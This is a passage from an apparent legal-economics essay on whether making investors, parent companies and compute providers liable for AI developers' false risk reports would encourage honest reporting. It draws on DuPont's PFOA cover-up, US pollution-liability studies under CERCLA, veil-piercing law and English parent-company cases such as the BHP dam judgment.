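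Suppose a backer owes $100 million for each false risk report that the authorities detect. Without an audit, 40% of reports are false and the authorities detect 10% of those, so the backer expects to pay $4 million per report (0.4 × 0.1 × 100). An audit costs $1 million and halves the share of false reports to 20%, but it also creates records that raise the detection rate to 60%. With the audit, the backer expects to pay $13 million per report, made up of $12 million in penalties (0.2 × 0.6 × 100) and $1 million for the audit, so it does not audit.

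The public would be much better off with the audit, which reduces the number of false and undetected reports from 36 in every 100 to eight.

Reducing the penalty for backers that promptly disclose what they find can change the decision. The table shows the backer's expected cost per report, in millions of dollars, if backers that audit disclose every falsehood they find.

| Penalty for each detected false report | Cost without audit | Cost with audit | Does the backer audit? |
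|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 13 | No |
| 1,000 | 40 | 121 | No |
| 100, cut to 10 for prompt disclosure | 4 | 2.2 | Yes |

Raising the penalty does not help, because it adds more to the cost of auditing than to the cost of not auditing. Hamdani and Klement similarly argue that harsh penalties on professional firms can discourage them from monitoring for misconduct. At a flat penalty of $100 million, the audit would pay for itself only if it cut the share of false reports from 40% to below 5%.

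The problem is smaller if the audit comes before publication, because a backer that finds an error in a draft can have it corrected, leaving no false statement to punish. Suppose a review of drafts also costs $1 million and halves the share of false reports, but leaves no evidence about the errors it misses, so the detection rate stays at 10%. The backer's expected cost is then $3 million, and it carries out the review even at the flat penalty. Arlen and Kraakman likewise find that a flat penalty works well for measures that prevent wrongdoing without making it easier to detect, but badly for monitoring, investigation and reporting.

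### How large should the reduction be?

Arlen and Kraakman favour a high penalty for firms that fail to monitor, investigate and report, and a lower one for firms that do all three. They would keep the lower penalty above zero, because a firm that never had to pay for the harm would do too much of the business that causes it. Similarly, a backer that never had to pay would fund too many dishonest developers.

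They set each penalty by dividing the harm from a wrong by the chance of detecting it. If a false report does $10 million of harm, the full penalty is $100 million, based on a 10% chance of detection, and the reduced penalty is about $16.7 million, based on a 60% chance. The backer's expected cost is then $4 million without an audit and $3 million with one, which equals the cost to society of false reports and auditing in each case. Lowering the reduced penalty to $10 million gives the backer a stronger reason to audit, but it then pays an average of only $6 million for a false report that does $10 million of harm.

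The reduction also has to be large enough to make a backer disclose a false report it has found. If the authorities had only a 10% chance of discovering the false report themselves, the expected penalty for hiding it would be $10 million, the same as for disclosing it. The audit records should raise that chance and so make disclosure cheaper.

However, disclosing a bad finding can cost an investor much more than the penalty for hiding it. Suppose disclosure would cut the developer's value by $30 billion and the investor owns 10% of the shares, so the investor would lose $3 billion. If a hidden finding has a one-in-four chance of coming out, the penalty would have to exceed about $9 billion, on top of the lost share value, before disclosure became cheaper. The developer would also want to keep the finding private, so the two could agree to correct the next report quietly and say nothing about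 the last one. A cloud firm with no shares in the developer would lose less from disclosure.

A backer might also promise an audit and then not do it properly. If the developer believed the promise, only 20% of its reports would be false, and without a proper audit the authorities would detect only 10% of those. The backer would expect to pay $2 million, slightly less than the $2.2 million that a real audit would cost it with the reduced penalty of $10 million. A developer would notice if no auditors came, but it might not know how thorough they had been. If it guessed that they had not been thorough, it would go back to misreporting. Arlen and Kraakman would reduce the penalty only if the firm actually monitored, and would set the full penalty high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. In the example, a full penalty of $120 million would raise the expected cost of not auditing properly to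 $2.4 million, more than the cost of a real audit.

The law could instead bar the authorities from using an audit against the backer that paid for it. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that officials would ignore what they had learned. They also object to the broader privilege that some US states gave companies' environmental audits, because it kept the evidence from being used against the individuals responsible.

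### How DuPont kept its evidence private

DuPont used PFOA, a toxic chemical that persists in the environment and builds up in human blood, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstructed the company's reasoning from internal documents that emerged in lawsuits. In 1984, DuPont learned that PFOA had reached local drinking water. It could have cut its emissions by building and running an incinerator for about $19 million in 1984 money. DuPont chose not to, and more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales estimated the resulting harm to nearby residents' health at $369 million, using deliberately cautious assumptions.

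By 2017 DuPont had paid about $1.1 billion in known fines and settlements. Because the payments came so late, they were worth only about $100 million when discounted to 1984. Even if an executive had foreseen the size of these payments, building the incinerator would have saved money only if the chance of having to pay was above 19%. Shapira and Zingales cannot tell what chance the executives had in mind, but think it was probably below 19%, because the company's exposure depended on several unlikely events.

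Making DuPont's shareholders liable would not have solved the problem, because the company could already afford to pay. It escaped liability for decades because it controlled the evidence. In 1981 it tested the babies of seven women who had worked with PFOA, found that two had birth defects, and told neither the authorities nor the neighbours. An in-house lawyer taught staff how to avoid leaving written evidence. Executives who received a 1994 memo on the chemical's effects had to return their numbered copies for shredding.

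DuPont also reported to regulators in ways that revealed little. US law required a company to report evidence that a chemical posed a "substantial risk", which let DuPont argue that its evidence fell short. It used several different names for PFOA in its filings. After tests around the plant found more PFOA than DuPont's own limit of one part per billion, the company raised the limit to 150. A developer that writes its own safety framework could similarly move a threshold that its model was about to cross.

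When DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Penalties for misreporting may encourage AI developers to make the same choice. A developer that never tests for a dangerous capability has no test results that could contradict its report, although a court might still find it unreasonable to claim that an untested model is safe.

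3M, DuPont's main supplier of PFOA, is an example of how a compute provider might behave. It told DuPont about a study in which the chemical had damaged rat fetuses, and in 1986 it warned DuPont to burn its PFOA waste or send it to a commercial landfill, but DuPont did neither. Both companies kept what they knew from the public. When 3M stopped supplying PFOA in the early 2000s, DuPont began making its own. Few AI developers could replace their chip supply so easily, but a developer could move to another cloud firm.

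Shapira and Zingales warn that harsher penalties may give companies more reason to suppress evidence. One of their proposals is to let private individuals sue polluters on the government's behalf, which would encourage employees to come forward. An AI developer's researchers would usually know about a false report before an investor would.

The DuPont study also offers some evidence that reducing penalties brings out hidden information. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let chemical companies report past risks without facing full sanctions. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined, so companies had evidently been withholding a lot. But this was a one-off amnesty that cleared a backlog. A permanent reduction in penalties might bring in fewer reports, especially from companies that still expected to escape detection.

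### Saying less

A penalty for false statements can also make reports vaguer. If a developer reports a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe, a court can compare that figure with the developer's files. If the developer reports only that it considers the risk low, a false statement is much harder to prove.

Honest developers have reason to be vague too. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a court would wrongly find a candid estimate careless, and that the developer's backers would then owe $1 billion. Publishing the estimate exposes the backers to $50 million in expected penalties, almost all of which a vaguer sentence would avoid. The Heritage Foundation argues that honest people become more likely to distort what they disclose as fraud offences become vaguer and guilt becomes easier to prove.

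SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they cannot stay entirely silent, but it lets them decide how much detail to give. They can also avoid the subject in interviews and leave out anything the law does not require. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had each been liable for errors in Anthropic's August 2026 report, their lawyers would probably have advised the company to cut the alarming passages that, by Mowshowitz's account, it had no duty to publish.

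Readers could discourage vague reports by treating vagueness as a bad sign, since a developer with reassuring evidence would then want to be specific. Backers are well placed to do this because they can refuse to invest until the developer gives details. The public would benefit only if those details were published.

### Evidence from other kinds of report

No study has tested whether a liable backer makes AI risk reports more honest. Bellon's research on lenders measured how much firms polluted, and a firm can pollute less without reporting more truthfully.

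The closest thing to a backer's audit is METR's reviews of Anthropic, which found problems that outside readers would have missed. But METR had no money at stake, and Anthropic had the right to veto at least one of the reviews. A liable backer would have more reason to look for problems and might refuse to accept a veto, but it would also have more reason to keep its findings private.

Anthropic would probably not open its files to Google, which builds competing models. If Google were liable for Anthropic's misreporting, it might therefore have to rely on an outside evaluator. Arlen and Kraakman point out that a firm can withhold information from hired monitors and privately persuade them to overlook what they find. Eckstein and Shapira, in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, would give a company credit for using outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability or at least have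 to work transparently.

An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that hired checkers can report more honestly when the companies they check don't choose or pay them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied a system in which industrial plants paid their own auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. Those auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions.

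Backers could copy part of this design by paying evaluators from a shared fund and letting someone other than the developer choose them. This would work best for results that a second evaluator can check, such as whether a model gives expert help with a biological weapon. Nobody can remeasure a 1% annual chance of catastrophe as an inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, so an evaluator who wanted to please the developer could still approve a low estimate with little risk of being contradicted.

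## What happened when lenders and parent companies were liable for pollution?

Researchers have used two changes in US law to study how extended liability affects pollution. In the early 1990s, some federal courts were much more willing than others to make lenders and parent companies pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. Congress then shielded lenders nationwide in 1996, and the Supreme Court gave parent companies more protection in 1998. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon) studied plants whose lenders had become less liable, and *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied plants whose parent companies had. In both studies, the plants reported more pollution after liability fell.

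### Who pays under Superfund

Both tests concern CERCLA, or Superfund. Congress passed it in 1980, after chemicals leaking from an old industrial dump at Love Canal, in New York State, drove hundreds of families from their homes. The law lets the EPA clean up a contaminated site and bill those responsible, or order them to do the work. Those responsible include the site's current owner and operator, anyone who owned or operated it when the waste was dumped, companies that arranged for their waste to go there, and the transporters who took it.

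CERCLA liability is strict, so a company pays even if it followed every rule of the time. It also covers waste dumped before 1980. Liability is normally joint and several, so the EPA can collect the whole cost from any one party unless there is a sound basis for dividing it. Suppose five companies used a dump that costs $30 million to clean up, and four of them have since gone bankrupt. The fifth can owe all $30 million even if it brought only 5% of the waste, which would make its own share $1.5 million.

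Real cleanups cost about that much. Bellon cites an average of $25 million to $30 million in 1995, and Akey and Appel cite $43 million for sites on the EPA's priority list. The bill can be far larger, because the law sets no upper limit. The Love Canal cleanup took 21 years and cost $400 million. The EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura, but all three companies filed for bankruptcy and the EPA recovered only a fraction of each claim.

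When a polluter cannot pay, its bank is an obvious source of money. Many business loans are secured by an asset, such as a factory, that the lender can seize if the borrower does not repay. In some states a mortgage technically makes the lender an owner of the property, and CERCLA makes owners liable. Congress therefore exempted lenders that hold an ownership interest mainly to protect their loan and do not take part in managing the site. The 1980 law did not define taking part in management.

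### How the rules for lenders changed

In *United States v. Mirabile* (1985), one of the first cases on lenders' liability for pollution, a federal court in Pennsylvania distinguished a borrower's finances from its daily production. A bank could give financial advice without becoming liable, but it lost its exemption from liability if it took part in operations or waste disposal. Seizing the property was riskier. In 1986 a Maryland court made a bank pay for a cleanup after it had foreclosed on a polluted site and taken ownership. Read (1992), in *The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation and Liability Act After United States v. Fleet Factors*, describes the Maryland case as an early step in widening lenders' liability.

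The biggest change came in 1990, in *United States v. Fleet Factors*. The lender had financed a textile mill that went bankrupt and left hazardous waste behind. The federal appeals court for the 11th Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, said that a lender could be liable if it was involved enough in a borrower's financial management to show that it could have influenced how the borrower handled its waste, even if it never used that influence. This became known as the capacity-to-influence test.

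The test put careful lenders at the most risk of liability. Banks usually protect their collateral by writing conditions into the loan and inspecting the property, and both give them influence over the borrower. A bank that monitored its borrower closely could therefore create evidence against itself, much as a company that polices its staff does in Arlen's work on corporate crime. In *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries*, Buzbee (1996) thought the ruling might have led lenders to avoid risky collateral and to stop supervising the borrowers they kept.

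Other courts disagreed with the *Fleet Factors* ruling. In *Bergsoe*, the 9th Circuit held that a lender lost its exemption only if it actually managed the site to some degree. The Supreme Court declined to review *Fleet Factors*, so a lender's risk depended on where the borrower's plant was. In 1992 the EPA tried to settle the matter with a rule that largely followed *Bergsoe* and also protected lenders that foreclosed and then made reasonable efforts to sell. The federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in *Kelley v. EPA* because Congress had left the scope of liability to the courts. The EPA kept following the rule's policy in its own cases, but Buzbee notes that this did not bind private parties suing to recover cleanup costs.

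Congress ended the disagreement on September 30, 1996, with the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act. Its sponsors put it into a huge spending bill, and neither house held a public hearing on its wording. The Act says that a mere capacity to influence a site does not make a lender liable. A lender now loses its exemption only if it takes control of decisions about the borrower's environmental compliance or runs the site as a manager would. The Act also lists safe harbours, which are things a lender can do without becoming liable:

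- write environmental conditions and promises into the loan contract
- monitor whether the borrower keeps them, and inspect the site
- require the borrower to deal with a leak or the threat of one
- give financial or other advice to prevent a default or protect the value of the collateral
- renegotiate the loan, or use its legal remedies if the borrower breaks the terms
- foreclose, if it then tries to sell the property promptly on reasonable terms.

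The Act allows all these things but requires none of them, so a bank that never visits a borrower's plant has the same protection as one that inspects it every month. Buzbee also noticed that trustees lose their exemption under the same Act if they are negligent, while the lenders' exemption has no such condition.

Shareholders received no comparable protection, so Buzbee expected some investors in polluting businesses to lend money instead of buying shares. The Act did not specify whether a lender could add stock options to its loan and keep the exemption. If a lender could do both, an investor would have a lender's protection and much of a shareholder's profit.

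The Act therefore let lenders monitor borrowers without becoming liable themselves, but it also reduced their incentive to do so. Buzbee expected the reduced incentive to matter more. Before the Act, banks had unofficially helped the EPA by ordering more site investigations than the agency could have paid for, and Buzbee predicted that they would order fewer.

### What plants did once their lenders were safe

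Bellon tested this with a difference-in-differences comparison. Before the Act, lenders to plants in the 11th Circuit were more exposed to liability than lenders elsewhere, and afterwards the same rule applied to all lenders. If pollution had risen by 10% in the 11th Circuit and fallen by 3% elsewhere, for example, the method would attribute the 13-percentage-point gap to the Act.

This comparison works only if the two groups of plants would have changed in the same way without the ruling. That is more plausible because the *Fleet Factors* ruling was partly a matter of chance. One of the judges assigned to the case had been murdered before the decision, and another was a visiting district judge, so only one regular member of the 11th Circuit took part. The ruling is therefore unlikely to reflect a regional attitude to pollution that might have affected plants in other ways.

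The 2021 draft of the study covers about 3,400 plants owned by 1,200 firms from 1992 to 1999, including about 250 plants in the 11th Circuit. Bellon matched confidential Census records on the plants' output, costs and staff with EPA records of the chemicals they released, the rules they broke and the steps they took to reduce pollution. Bellon then followed each chemical at each plant over time, allowing for trends in the use of that chemical and in the plant's industry.

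After the Act, on-site pollution covered by CERCLA rose by 13.2% at plants in the 11th Circuit relative to other plants, or by 13.7% when Bellon also controlled for each plant's output and inputs. Plants became 2.9 percentage points less likely to change their production process to prevent pollution, a fall of 36.64% according to the draft.

The share of plants with at least one hazardous-waste violation in a year also rose by 2.5 percentage points, a 21.2% increase from an average of 11.9%. The draft's abstract gives 17.54% for violations, but the results give that figure for the chance that a plant released a given chemical on its site at all.

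Output did not rise measurably, which suggests that plants did not pollute more simply because safer lending had made credit cheaper and let them expand. On one measure, the data are hard to reconcile with an increase in output of more than 0.3%. Employment grew by 2.08%, about ten extra workers at a plant with 500, while wages barely changed. Bellon argues that liable banks had pushed borrowers to buy cleaner equipment, which also served as collateral, and that when the pressure eased, firms bought less equipment and used more labour.

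Air pollution provided a check, because releases into the air do not expose a plant to CERCLA cleanup costs. If a regional boom had caused the increase, air pollution should have risen too, but it fell by about 0.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The two groups had also followed similar trends before 1995, and twelve measures of state taxes, budgets and economic conditions changed no differently in the 11th Circuit than elsewhere after the Act.

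The increase was also largest at firms whose lenders would have had the most to fear from liability. It was about 15 percentage points larger at firms with a lot of debt than at firms with little, and 14 points larger at firms closer to bankruptcy. It was larger for cancer-causing chemicals than for others, and smaller at younger firms, which tend to have less old contamination. This pattern is hard to explain unless lenders had been influencing their borrowers. But the draft had no good data on bank loans, so that influence is inferred from how the plants behaved.

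Several things weaken the evidence. All the affected plants were in one court's territory, so any other change there around 1996 that affected land and water pollution but not air pollution would look like an effect of the Act. The result remained significant when Bellon calculated the margin of error in several ways, but none of these methods removes the problem of having only one affected circuit. The increase also appears when the comparison covers only 1995 and 1996, although the Act did not become law until the end of September 1996. Banks may have become less strict while Congress was still debating the bill, or something else may already have been changing. The violations result also depends on adjusting for trends over time, and without that adjustment violations appear to fall.

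The study's current version, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Census Bureau, 2026), still finds that pollution rose. But it finds that investment in cleaner technology fell by 14.7%, less than half the figure in the draft. It also reports small effects on production and employment, whereas the draft found no significant change in production. Because the revision was so large, the direction of the draft's results is more reliable than its exact figures, including the 13.7%.

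The 2026 version also adds evidence that lenders facing more liability charged more for loans, and that they may have used shorter loans to monitor borrowers. A bank that has to decide every year whether to renew a loan can ask for improvements each time. But a short loan also lets a bank leave before a problem is discovered, and Buzbee thought lenders had less reason to investigate a borrower who would repay them soon.

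In Pitchford's model, liable lenders charge more for loans, which makes borrowers less careful. Here, plants polluted less while their lenders were liable and charging more because of it. The lenders' influence seems to have outweighed any harm the higher price did to borrowers' incentives.

### What subsidiaries did once their parents were safe

The law on parent companies changed in a similar way. Before 1998, some appeals courts held a parent liable for cleanup as an operator of its subsidiary's site if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely could have. The Supreme Court rejected both tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. A parent is now liable as an operator only if it operated the polluting site itself, although a court can still hold it responsible for the subsidiary's liability under the ordinary rules for piercing the corporate veil.

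Akey and Appel compared plants in circuits where the ruling gave parents new protection with plants in circuits where parents already had it. The study covers 6,953 parent companies, with an average of 2.8 subsidiary plants each. It compares plants with the same parent, which is a stronger design than comparing different companies. A reckless chief executive or a shortage of money at the parent would affect its plants in both groups of circuits, so neither would explain a difference between those plants.

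Over the next five years, the affected plants increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the others. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution, which is close to Bellon's revised figure for lenders. Neither output nor employment changed detectably. Parents probably did not create the gap by moving their dirtiest work to the newly protected plants, because that would likely have changed those plants' output.

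The increase was concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. It was also concentrated in groups that already had environmental liabilities, were close to financial distress, or paid executives in ways that rewarded risk-taking. Akey and Appel suggest that companies short of money put off spending on pollution control to meet more urgent needs.

Investors seem to have recognized that the protection was valuable to parent companies. Around the time of the oral arguments, shares in the parents most exposed to the decision gained about 1% more than expected. The subsidiaries became more likely to have a high-risk credit score. The estimates also suggest that more of them eventually closed, but that result is too imprecise to rely on.

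The two studies don't show that lenders influence pollution more than parents do, because *Bestfoods* and the 1996 Act changed liability by different amounts, and a parent still loses what it has invested in a subsidiary that fails. The finding about solvency is more useful for a wholly owned AI developer. Making Alphabet liable for Google DeepMind would add little pressure if DeepMind had enough assets to pay for the harm itself, and a good deal more if it had almost none.

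Parent companies can also place dangerous work in subsidiaries far down the corporate structure. A 2024 study by Juyoung Lee and Pratima Bansal, as summarised by the Strategic Management Society, examined 7,400 business locations owned by the 67 largest US chemical groups. Only 6% of the locations did highly polluting work, and most of those were several layers below the parent. Each extra layer was associated with a 39% increase in toxic emissions.

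That figure is a correlation, so it does not show that adding a layer above a clean plant would make it 39% dirtier. Chemical groups may put their plants at the bottom of the corporate tree simply because production companies belong there. A comparison between states is more suggestive. Polluting sites were more likely to be further down the tree where the parent's home state had strict environmental standards, but about as likely to be part of the parent itself where standards were weak. Bansal's explanation is that distance makes it harder to prove that a parent took part in the pollution, and easier for the parent to say it did not know.

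### Did liable banks stop lending?

Banks had warned that liability would cut off credit, and committees in both houses of Congress held hearings on this in 1991. Read argued that lenders could not tell how much involvement would make them liable, so small businesses would find loans harder to get and would pay for the extra investigations. *Managing Lender Liability* (Leas and Hannaman, 2025) quotes a prediction that banks would also abandon troubled borrowers, causing more bankruptcies, and that old industrial land would stay empty.

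Those were forecasts, often by people who wanted the law changed. But according to edie, research showed that liability had significantly reduced US banks' willingness to lend to environmentally risky industries. Buzbee thought the greatest potential benefit of the 1996 Act was removing one obstacle to redeveloping polluted land, although borrowers might still struggle to get loans for other reasons.

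In Bellon's study, plants' output hardly grew after Congress removed the liability, which seems to suggest that fear of it had not deprived them of credit. But the average plant had 591 workers and produced goods worth $244 million a year, and the worst shortage of credit would have been among much smaller businesses.

Joint and several liability with no cap can give a bank good reason to keep lending to a chemical company and turn away a garage. Suppose the bank earns a margin of 2% a year on its loans, and each borrower has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of leaving it with a $30 million cleanup bill. The expected cost is $30,000 a year, whatever the size of the loan. On a $50 million loan to the chemical company, the bank earns $1 million a year, so it can absorb the cost or raise the interest rate by 0.06 percentage points. On a $1 million loan to the garage, it earns only $20,000. It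 would have to raise the rate by three percentage points to cover the expected cost, and many banks would refuse the loan instead. Small AI developers could lose their backers in the same way, while the largest developers kept theirs.

Lenders can tighten credit even when they are not liable themselves. In 2008 the *Apex Oil* decision made it harder for companies to escape certain cleanup duties through bankruptcy, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Borrowing Costs, and Pollution Prevention Activities*, by Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, found that financially stressed firms with those duties then paid more to borrow and received lower bond ratings, and that their share prices fell. As in the other studies, the affected firms were those that might not be able to pay.

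Higher interest rates do not necessarily make borrowers pollute less. *Priced Only When It Hurts* (Ongena, Qui and colleagues, 2026) found that while US banks had plenty of capital, they largely ignored pollution risk when pricing loans. When regulators began to test whether a bank could survive a crisis, it raised polluters' rates about as much as if their credit rating had dropped one or two notches, but emissions did not fall. These banks were short of capital and were not newly liable for pollution, so the finding does not contradict Bellon's. But it suggests that liable lenders improve borrowers' conduct more through the requirements they set than through the interest they charge.

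Bellon reports that Choy and co-authors (2021) found that banks write loan terms requiring borrowers to clean up contamination, carry out environmental audits and tell the bank about environmental incidents. A borrower that breaks these terms may have to repay the loan early. The 1996 safe harbours protect such terms. Banks use them even though the Act shields banks from most cleanup costs, because polluted collateral is worth less and a borrower with a large cleanup bill may not repay. Lenders therefore do some checking without being liable, though Bellon's results suggest that they do more when they are liable.

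The borrower's duty to report incidents is the closest parallel to an honest risk report, but it requires the borrower to tell only the bank, so a borrower can meet it without telling neighbours about a leak.

### How much of this applies to risk reports?

Both main studies depend on plants reporting their pollution honestly, and neither measured whether they did. The EPA's inventory of toxic releases consists of plants' own reports. A plant whose lender or parent might have to pay for a cleanup had a reason to understate what it put into the ground, and that reason weakened when the lender or parent gained protection from liability. Some of the increase in reported pollution could therefore reflect more truthful reporting. The comparison with air pollution does not rule this out, because plants had no CERCLA liability for air pollution and so no such reason to understate it.

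Much of the increase appears to have been real. The violations in Bellon's data come from enforcement records, so they do not depend on a plant's own account of its releases, although the result for violations was the fragile one. Some are paperwork failures, such as poor labels or missing records for hazardous waste, but the draft does not report these separately. Akey and Appel found no change in plants' operating practices, a category that includes better record keeping. Backers' liability seems to have affected what plants spent on equipment, but neither study shows that it made their records more accurate.

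Pollution is also a much easier risk for a backer to judge than an AI catastrophe. About one plant in eight broke a hazardous-waste rule in any given year, and the EPA's priority list contains more than 1,300 sites. A bank could learn from those cases which borrowers were dangerous, and could pay a consultant to test the soil. AI developers' backers have no record of past catastrophes. A typical cleanup also cost tens of millions of dollars, which a large bank could pay. Bellon notes that even in models where a powerful lender makes its borrower more careful, that result can fail to hold if the liability or the chance of an accident is too large. A $100 billion loss could well exceed that limit.

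The lenders in these studies also held collateral, which gave them part of their reason to check for contamination, because undiscovered contamination could lower the value of property they might have to seize and sell. An investor in an AI developer can instead gain from a report that understates its risks. A compute provider keeps its chips even if the developer fails, and the chips don't lose value when a customer lies about its models. Liability would therefore have to give investors and compute providers most of their reason to check.

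Finally, both studies measured what happened when liability was removed. Bellon's data begin in 1992, two years after *Fleet Factors*, so banks had had time to drop the borrowers they considered too risky. The plants in the study had kept operating through that period. A new rule for AI would instead impose liability on backers who invested on the understanding that they could lose only their money. Neither study shows how many would stay.

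## Can a parent company or an investor be made to pay under present law?

No American law lists who must pay for understated AI risk the way CERCLA does for polluted sites. SB 53 and the RAISE Act fine only the developer, so anyone who wants money from its parent company or investors must rely on older rules that courts and legislatures made for other kinds of wrong. Under those rules, liability depends on how far the parent or investor controlled the developer, what it did itself or what it knew. In the United States, owning shares does not by itself create liability under any of them.

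### Piercing the corporate veil

When a subsidiary cannot pay its debts, a creditor can ask a court to pierce the corporate veil and collect from the parent company. Judges word the test differently, but most versions require the creditor to prove that the parent dominated the subsidiary so completely that the two did not really act as separate companies, that the parent used this control to commit a fraud or a similar wrong, and that the misuse caused the creditor's loss.

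Choosing a subsidiary's directors, approving its budget and sharing some managers with it are ordinary parts of ownership and do not amount to domination. Courts look for signs that the group itself ignored the separation between the companies, such as mixed bank accounts or a subsidiary that never had enough money for its business.

The misuse requirement is usually harder to meet. In *Sonora Diamond* (2000), a California appeals court said that the rule protects unpaid creditors only when they face some kind of bad faith. Delaware, where OpenAI's main companies are incorporated, is stricter. Its courts require fraud or injustice in the use of the corporate structure itself. Courts elsewhere often apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated.

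A false risk report would rarely meet that requirement. Suppose a parent company owns the developer from the earlier example, which has $20 billion in assets and reported a 1% risk as 0.1%. If the $100 billion loss then happens, the false report may help make the developer liable, but the developer could have made the same report without a parent.

The case against the parent would be stronger if it had read the 1% estimate and moved $15 billion out of the developer before the disaster. The parent would then have used the corporate boundary to keep money from victims it had reason to expect, leaving them $15 billion worse off. Even so, a court might apply the separate law on fraudulent transfers and order only the return of the $15 billion, leaving the other $80 billion unpaid.

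Robert Thompson's 1991 study of about 1,600 US decisions found that courts pierced the veil in about 40% of them. The rate was 42% in contract cases but only 31% in tort cases, the kind that disaster victims would bring. Peter Oh's 2010 study of 2,908 decisions found an overall rate of just under half. Tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims in that study, and claims involving fraud succeeded most often. John Matheson's 2009 study, which covered only parents and subsidiaries, found that courts pierced the veil in about one case in five.

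These studies cover disputes that ended in a reported decision. They leave out cases that settled and claims that nobody brought because they looked hopeless, so a new plaintiff's chances could be quite different.

Thompson found no decision that made the shareholders of a public company pay its debts. That is reassuring for people who own shares in Alphabet, but Alphabet itself would be liable if a court pierced the corporate veil between it and one of its subsidiaries. A minority investor in OpenAI or Anthropic faces much less risk, because it would be very hard to show that one of several large investors completely controlled the company.

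English law makes piercing the corporate veil harder still. The Supreme Court said in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013) that a court can do it only when someone uses a company to evade a legal duty they already have. A group that sets up an AI subsidiary years before any disaster is not evading a duty to the future victims, because it doesn't yet have one. In 1990, in a case about the asbestos company Cape, the Court of Appeal accepted that a group may arrange its business so that future liabilities fall on one subsidiary and not on the rest of the group.

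### When the parent takes part in safety decisions

A plaintiff can sue a parent company for its own conduct without piercing the corporate veil. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent that ran a polluting site can still be held directly liable, and similar rules apply to ordinary accidents.

In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the families of two workers killed in a refinery fire blamed the parent company's cost-cutting. The Illinois Supreme Court said a parent can be liable if it goes beyond an owner's normal role, specifically directs or authorises how the subsidiary does the work, disregards the subsidiary's own interests and could have foreseen the injury. Setting a tight budget is not enough on its own to make the parent liable.

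Many US courts also recognise a duty that a company takes on voluntarily. A parent that agrees to do safety work for its subsidiary may owe a duty of care to outsiders. It can be liable if its carelessness makes the danger worse, if it has taken over a duty that the subsidiary owed to those outsiders, or if people were hurt because someone relied on its work.

Suppose a parent's executives order a developer to cut two months from a model's safety tests and to report the risk as low. Victims of a later disaster would need evidence of the order, and would have to show that the missing tests would probably have revealed the problem and that a reasonable company would then have fixed it or held the model back. The false report would help prove that the executives knew of the danger, but it would be a cause of the harm only if an honest report would have led someone, such as a regulator, to step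 in.

A parent can reduce this risk by staying out of safety decisions, just as banks could after *Fleet Factors* by staying away from their borrowers' waste. A parent has less incentive to stay out than the banks did, because it should not be liable if it takes part carefully. Banks had no such defence because liability under CERCLA is strict.

The English courts have gone further. In 2012 the Court of Appeal held Cape liable to David Chandler, who had developed asbestosis after working for one of its subsidiaries, which no longer existed. The court found that Cape itself owed Chandler a duty of care because it knew more than the subsidiary about the dangers of asbestos, knew that the working conditions were unsafe, and should have foreseen that the subsidiary would rely on it. An AI developer's parent may instead know less than its subsidiary about the dangers, since the developer's researchers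 probably understand the models better than anyone at the parent does.

Superior knowledge is only one way to establish a duty. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), about pollution from a copper mine in Zambia, the Supreme Court asked how far the parent had taken over, supervised or advised on the relevant work. It added that a parent may take on responsibility by claiming in public that it supervises its subsidiaries, even if it does not. In *Okpabi v Shell* (2021), about oil spills in Nigeria, the court confirmed that the parent need not control the subsidiary's whole business. In both cases it decided only that the claims were strong enough to go ahead in England, not that the parent was liable.

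The point about public claims applies especially to risk reports. If a parent announces that its own board reviews every frontier model before release, an English court could hold it to the responsibility it has claimed. The parent's safest course would then be to promise less oversight in public.

### The BHP judgment

In November 2025, Mrs Justice O'Farrell of the High Court in London found the mining company BHP liable for the 2015 collapse of the Fundão dam near Mariana, in Brazil. Sidley's *English High Court Finds BHP Liable in Landmark £36 Billion Fundão Dam* (2025) describes the ruling as the first to find a UK-based parent liable for an overseas subsidiary's actions. More than 600,000 claimants are seeking about £36 billion.

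BHP and another mining company, Vale, each owned half of Samarco, the dam's operator. As Linklaters explains, Brazilian law obliges a "polluter" to repair environmental damage regardless of fault. The judge held that BHP was a polluter because BHP and Vale were together Samarco's controlling shareholder and "directing mind". She also found BHP negligent under the Brazilian Civil Code. According to Mondaq, BHP had used its powers under the shareholders' agreement to control Samarco's strategy, and had monitored and helped manage its projects.

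Both sides in the BHP case agreed that Brazilian law decided who was liable (Linklaters, *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse*), so the judgment does not show that a claim under English law would have succeeded. English courts treat the content of foreign law as a question of fact, which makes a judge's findings about it hard to overturn. Clifford Chance's *Where foreign law is fact, is appeal a fiction* (2026) reports that the Court of Appeal refused BHP permission to appeal in May 2026.

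The finding about joint control suggests that two large backers could both be liable for an AI developer that neither fully owned, if they ran it together and a law made controllers strictly liable. Neither California nor England has such a law for AI models.

The victims have also waited a long time. Dairy News Australia's *BHP denied UK bid to appeal over Brazil dam collapse* says the trial on damages should begin in April 2027, more than 11 years after the dam collapsed. As with DuPont, the delay weakens the deterrent.

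### Wholly owned and partly owned developers

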